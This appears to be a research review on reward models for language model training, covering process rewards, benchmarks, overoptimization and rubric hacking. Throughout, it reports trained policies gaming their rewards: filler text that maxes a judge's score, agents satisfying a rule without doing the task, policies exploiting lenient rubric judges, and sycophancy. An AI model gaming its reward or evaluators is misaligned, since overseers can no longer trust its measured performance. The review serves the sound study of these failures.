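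Zhong and colleagues support their claim about reinforcement learning by citing *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning model. In one paragraph of a supplement on unsuccessful attempts, DeepSeek's researchers describe three difficulties: defining a step in general reasoning, deciding whether an intermediate step is correct, and reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward. They conclude that the advantages were limited compared with the extra computation "in our experiments". They give no figures, and they say that their failures don't show that the approach cannot work. Zhong and colleagues change "our experiments" to "practical experiments", which makes one lab's experience sound like a general finding.

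DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome models for reasoning tasks, again because it feared reward hacking. It used fixed checks instead, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to reason without process rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* contains no comparison that shows whether adding process rewards to those checks would have helped.

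Liu and colleagues treat the question as open. They cite theoretical work suggesting that outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as process labels if the training data covers enough of the possible solutions. They also note that some experiments find a benefit from process rewards, and that the failures may come from poor implementation.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, ran the comparison that DeepSeek's account lacks. Their process reward is coarser than the name suggests, because a judge model reads the whole solution and gives its reasoning a single grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 instead of scoring each step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

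When the process grade was the only reward, accuracy on olympiad problems first rose to 44.0 percent. The answers then grew longer because the judge gave verbose answers higher grades. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum. By then, the policy was writing memorized filler unrelated to the questions.

Outcome-only training was stable, but it peaked at 46.3 percent and then declined. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, none is above average, so the group provides no training signal. By the end, 69 percent of the samples were in such groups.

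PAPO combines the two rewards by comparing process grades only among correct answers. Take a group with three correct answers, graded 1, 1 and 0.5, and one wrong answer:

| Answer | Outcome term | Process term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, graded 1 (two answers) | +0.58 | +0.71 | +1.28 |
| Correct, graded 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.41 | −0.84 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

A wrong answer can no longer gain from impressive-looking reasoning, and a group of correct answers still provides a signal if their grades differ. The method also discourages correct answers with lower grades, which could do harm if the judge is wrong about the reasoning. The tradeoff was worthwhile in these experiments. Results improved in 28 of 30 comparisons across five model configurations, and accuracy reached 51.3 percent.

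Two other methods from late 2026 concern the cost of step labels. TIPS, by Fan, Cong and colleagues, trains a generative reward model to check a solution in writing, label each step, and then judge the whole solution. The reward depends only on whether the final judgment is right. Careful checking tends to produce right judgments, so training improves the step labels without grading them. Training on 3,200 labeled solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above that of the 72-billion-parameter process model mentioned earlier.

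This largely removes the objection about labeling costs in mathematics. The gain in choosing answers was much smaller, from 72.8 to 73.3 percent with best-of-8, and the experiments didn't use TIPS to train a policy. The approach also depends on the base model. One weaker model kept improving at the final judgment while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut.

DM-PRM does train policies, in this case agents that act over many turns. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked a closed commercial model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, whether each step had made progress. They compared each answer with those for other steps in the same task and added the result to the usual outcome signal. The model needed no step labels or further training, but it was given whether each episode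 had succeeded.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, success rose from 66.3 to 90.0 percent on ALFWorld's household tasks and from 59.1 to 72.2 percent on WebShop, a simulated shop. Scoring took under 2 percent of the training time and cost less than $20 per run. At the start of training, for example, all eight attempts at most tasks fail. Step scores can still distinguish an agent that found the right object from one that wandered about, while outcome rewards treat both as failures.

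Results depended heavily on how the steps were scored. On ALFWorld, an agent trained with a simple rule against ineffective or repeated actions, in place of the decision model, reached only 11.4 percent after 60 iterations, compared with 37.1 percent with no step reward. The agent had learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. On WebShop, comparing every step with all the others taught the agent to browse instead of buy, because an untrained agent's purchases are usually wrong. The team had to compare purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

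These results contradict the survey's conclusion for small agents on long tasks, where step scores were easy to produce and very useful. They don't show whether the conclusion holds for large-scale training. A DM-PRM run used 19,200 episodes, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained only with fixed checks, used about 5.3 million answers. A run that long gives a policy far more opportunity to find flaws in a step reward, and PAPO's process-only run also seemed to work for its first 300 steps.

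## Benchmarks, reward hacking and bias

Zhong and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to tell whether a reward model is reliable before a long training run. The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward model and see how good it becomes, but this takes a lot of compute. The outcome also depends on the policy and the training settings, so a bad result doesn't prove that the reward model is bad. Tests on fixed examples avoid both problems, but their scores shift with an answer's style, subject and format, so a good test has to vary all of these.

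### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (2024) set the usual format for reward model benchmarks. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Accuracy is the share of items in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

Later benchmarks filled gaps in this design. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small changes in content and resists being swayed by style. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, which has 18,593 prompts, compared with RewardBench's 2,985. The paper also reports full RLHF training runs, done to see which test scores correlate with good policies. ProcessBench, the error-finding test described earlier, and PRMBench both evaluate process reward models. PRMBench has thousands of problems with labeled steps, and it also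 covers subtle conditions, deceptive steps and problems with several valid solutions.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the original test. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the reward model usually has to pick one right answer out of four. One of the six domains, precise instructions, includes demands such as answering without the letter u. Another, Ties, uses prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several right answers. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

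Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the new format, in which a model must prefer the right answer to three wrong ones instead of one. If its errors were independent, a model that wins 95.1 percent of pairs would beat all three wrong answers only 86 percent of the time. The model with that RewardBench score got 76.5 on RewardBench 2, so the new format could account for about half of its drop.

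Two benchmarks test reward models on longer texts. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses answers of at least 200 tokens and often several thousand. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses reports that AI agents wrote after searching the web. The last column of the table shows the results on all four tests for one discriminative model with 70 billion parameters, trained by Malik and colleagues.

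| Benchmark | Answers per item | Best listed score | The 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 95.1 | 90.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | mostly 4 | 84.1 | 76.1 |
| Long-form RewardBench | 4, or 2 for reasoning | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| DeepResearch RewardBench | 2 to 4 | 78.9 | 63.8 |

The two newest benchmarks give different results on whether discriminative or generative reward models are better. On long-form answers, discriminative models did slightly better overall, although a generative judge led on reasoning, with 90.2. On research reports, all seven large generative judges beat every discriminative model. Length may explain some of the difference. The chosen long-form answers average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher has an advantage. Huang and colleagues reply that longer answers are often better in these tasks.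 The research reports in each item differ in length by at most 10 percent, which removes the advantage of favoring longer text.

The generative judges' lead also depends on seeing the reports side by side. When they scored each report separately, their accuracy fell by about 25 points on pairs and 28 on groups of four, partly because they kept giving scores of 80 or 85. Policy training usually relies on separate scores, so the side-by-side results overstate how useful these judges would be for training. Most of the judges in the two tests are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

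### Whether accuracy predicts performance in use

Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey on reasoning that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in best-of-N, search or reinforcement learning, and recommend tests closer to the intended use. RewardBench 2 provides the best evidence on this, and that evidence differs sharply between best-of-N and policy training.

A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is a good guide to its performance in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven standard tests. The models' average results across the tests correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

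A reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will work in policy training. RewardBench 2 reports PPO runs with 17 reward models on the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. DPO on the same preference data had raised that average to 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about the same level. Some of the highest-scoring ones barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. In the PPE experiments, higher RewardBench scores among the top models went with worse RLHF results.

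One reason is that accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which policy training depends on. A reward model that scores two answers 1.01 and 1.00 is as accurate as one that scores them 2 and 0, but under the same KL penalty it barely changes the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model.

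A reward model can also be accurate but fragile. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confidence in the right answer before and after changes such as typos or a new format, and tests whether drops in confidence are systematic across ten kinds of change. If confidence fell from 98 to 55 percent, the model would still choose correctly, so its accuracy would not change, but a slightly larger disturbance could reverse its choice.

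In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a test whose scores do correlate strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal state to detect six qualities, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. But on the easier version of the test, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 79.6 and an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 75.2. Much of what the classifier detects seems to be there before any reward training, so the test may partly measure the quality of the base model.

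### How optimization goes too far

Benchmarks test reward models on existing answers, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones and drifts towards whatever scores well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required too many human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

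The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two curves. Both use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score rises at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL penalty's $\beta$) sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero, with a score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a score of $\beta d$.

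With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each point on the curve corresponds to a number of samples:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Samples per prompt | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

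Going from 147 samples to 22,000 would take 150 times as much compute and give the user answers no better than the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they extended the data to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and could be optimized further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data size. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the original policy the gold score was the same with or without it, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao's team warns that this result may depend on the training settings.

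Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality. If a proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, then selecting answers that score 2 points higher still raises the true score by 1 point on average. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as the policy moves away from familiar text. For example, longer answers might nearly always be better in the training data, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

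Developers can't avoid overoptimization by switching to methods that use implicit rewards instead of a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods well, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

### The survey's account of reward hacking

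Zhong and colleagues treat overoptimization and reward hacking as two names for one problem. Usage in the field varies, and Gao and colleagues call overoptimization a special case of reward hacking. The distinction is useful because a policy might hack its reward while its overall quality is still rising, for instance if it learns to pad its answers but also becomes more accurate.

The survey also describes overoptimization as tuning a reward model too closely to a narrow metric, such as accuracy on one benchmark. This is a real problem, but it differs from the one in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, where the reward models stayed fixed and the policy changed.

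The survey lists reward tampering, misleading evaluators and sycophancy as causes of reward hacking. Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, so it is a form of hacking. Misleading evaluators is also a form, though it can become a cause if the next reward model is trained on their labels. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is usually a result. Annotators tend to like answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to agree. The underlying cause in all three cases is a gap between what earns reward and what people wanted.

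Part of that gap is between the reward model and the labels, which the gold-model experiment measures. The rest is between the labels and what people really want. Sycophancy is mostly a problem of this second kind, which the experiment can't detect because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

### Hacking a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics narrow the gap as intended in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge model to decide which criteria each answer met. The weak judge agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 83 percent of criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92 percent. The panel consisted of three frontier models from different companies, none of which was used in training.

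Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar errors, giving credit for meeting part of a criterion, for things an answer only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic.

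Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the panel's preference depended on whether it used the rubrics. With them, the panel preferred medical answers from the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without them, the same panel models preferred the original's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

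A likely explanation is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while under 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation correlational, and the judgments without rubrics also came from models. But judges usually err in favor of long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is more credible.

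### What the remedies leave unsolved

The survey names three remedies: ensembles, data augmentation and robust training. An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest score. If three models score a strange answer 4, 4 and 1, the policy receives a reward of only 1. This works when the models make different mistakes. If they all learned to favor long answers from the same data, even the lowest score for a long answer will be too high. Shared errors also appeared in the rubric experiment, where three frontier models from different companies mostly preferred the worse answers when they used the same incomplete rubric.

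Data augmentation adds training pairs that break a known shortcut, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so it can't target shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Removing a known shortcut may not be enough. In the DPO experiments, correcting for length changed the tradeoff between quality and KL divergence but didn't reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

Robust training covers methods that make the reward or the policy's training less sensitive to errors, for example by lowering rewards that the reward model is unsure about. Lowering these rewards most obviously targets unfamiliar answers, but it would miss mistakes the reward model is confident about, such as a learned preference for flattery.

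Collecting fresh labels during training addresses the drift more directly. If a developer splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the curve from Gao and colleagues predicts a gain of $\beta d \log k$ in the gold score. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which the experiments didn't test.

Another option is to accept that the reward will eventually fail and stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its context, and the team measures how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The drop shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, whereas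 the weak judge's reward gave no reason to stop. But the signal follows the panel's rubric score, so it wouldn't reveal an incomplete rubric.

### Biased judges

Zhong and colleagues warn that judges favor surface features such as length, concrete detail and certain formats, and that some popular benchmarks share the bias for format. A reward model with that bias can then score well on those benchmarks because of it. In the tests on research reports, changing the order of the reports also affected generative judges, shifting their accuracy by up to 7 points.

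Preference leakage is a less visible bias that can arise when the model that generates training data is related to the judge. The judge may then reward a policy trained on that data for its familiar style.

Both 2026 benchmarks could have a similar problem, because language models helped produce their labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored many of the research reports, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first. The effect is probably small, since two Qwen models finished only about a point behind and human experts removed labels they clearly disagreed with. On the long-form benchmark, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the answers for most of the items, yet it came last among the 22 models listed when it had to judge without those criteria. Having the right criteria seems to matter more here than being related to the model that produced the labels. Judging a report on the wrong criteria also caused 63.5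 percent of the 52 errors examined by hand in DeepResearch RewardBench.

### Rules, new tasks and stronger models

The survey's first suggestion for future research is to combine rule-based and learned rewards. Zhong and colleagues describe a division by task, with rules for mathematics and code and reward models for creative work, but many tasks don't fit neatly into either group. For example, a question about a photograph might ask for both the time on a clock and a description of the scene, and a program can check only the time.

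Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore grade checkable criteria differently from the rest. Their method, RLR³, is also relevant to another of the survey's directions, rewards for tasks that mix text with images. For a checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model judges the other criteria itself. When extracting a value, the model doesn't see the correct one, because it might copy that instead. It doesn't see the image either, because it might work out the solution itself and report a value that isn't in the answer. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, so extra detail can't make up for a basic mistake.

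RLR³ averaged slightly higher than rules alone over 15 benchmarks on each of three sets of training data (77.7 vs. 76.4, 78.1 vs. 76.4 and 78.2 vs. 77.4). The team picked each method's best checkpoint using the same 15 benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

The remaining direction is rewards for agents on long tasks, where Zhong and colleagues think the main difficulty is giving the agent steady rewards. The DM-PRM results described earlier suggest that step scores can do this for small agents. They also bear on the survey's first open question, whether rule-based rewards are enough. Zhong and colleagues call rules a good way to limit hacking, but doubt that they suffice when rewards are sparse or a task has no clear right answer. The agent that gamed the rule against repeated actions suggests another limit. A rule is safe when it checks the result people want, such as a correct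 answer, but a policy can exploit a rule that checks a stand-in for that result, just as it exploits a learned reward.

The hardest open question is how to prevent reward hacking once models surpass the best experts. The survey suggests weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor and, ideally, picks up what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Zhong and colleagues also say that rewards should be broader and more general, though this is more a goal than a method.

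Existing experiments offer only limited reassurance that larger policies won't exploit their judges more. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. In the medical runs with the weak judge, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all exploited it to about the same degree. Within these ranges, the quality of the judge mattered more than the size of the policy. However, none of these policies could deliberately manipulate its evaluator, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can. Gaps in judges' knowledge already cause some errors, including 4 of the 52 examined in DeepResearch RewardBench, where the judge marked true statements as false. Training a policy on such judgments would teach it to omit true statements that fall outside its judge's knowledge.
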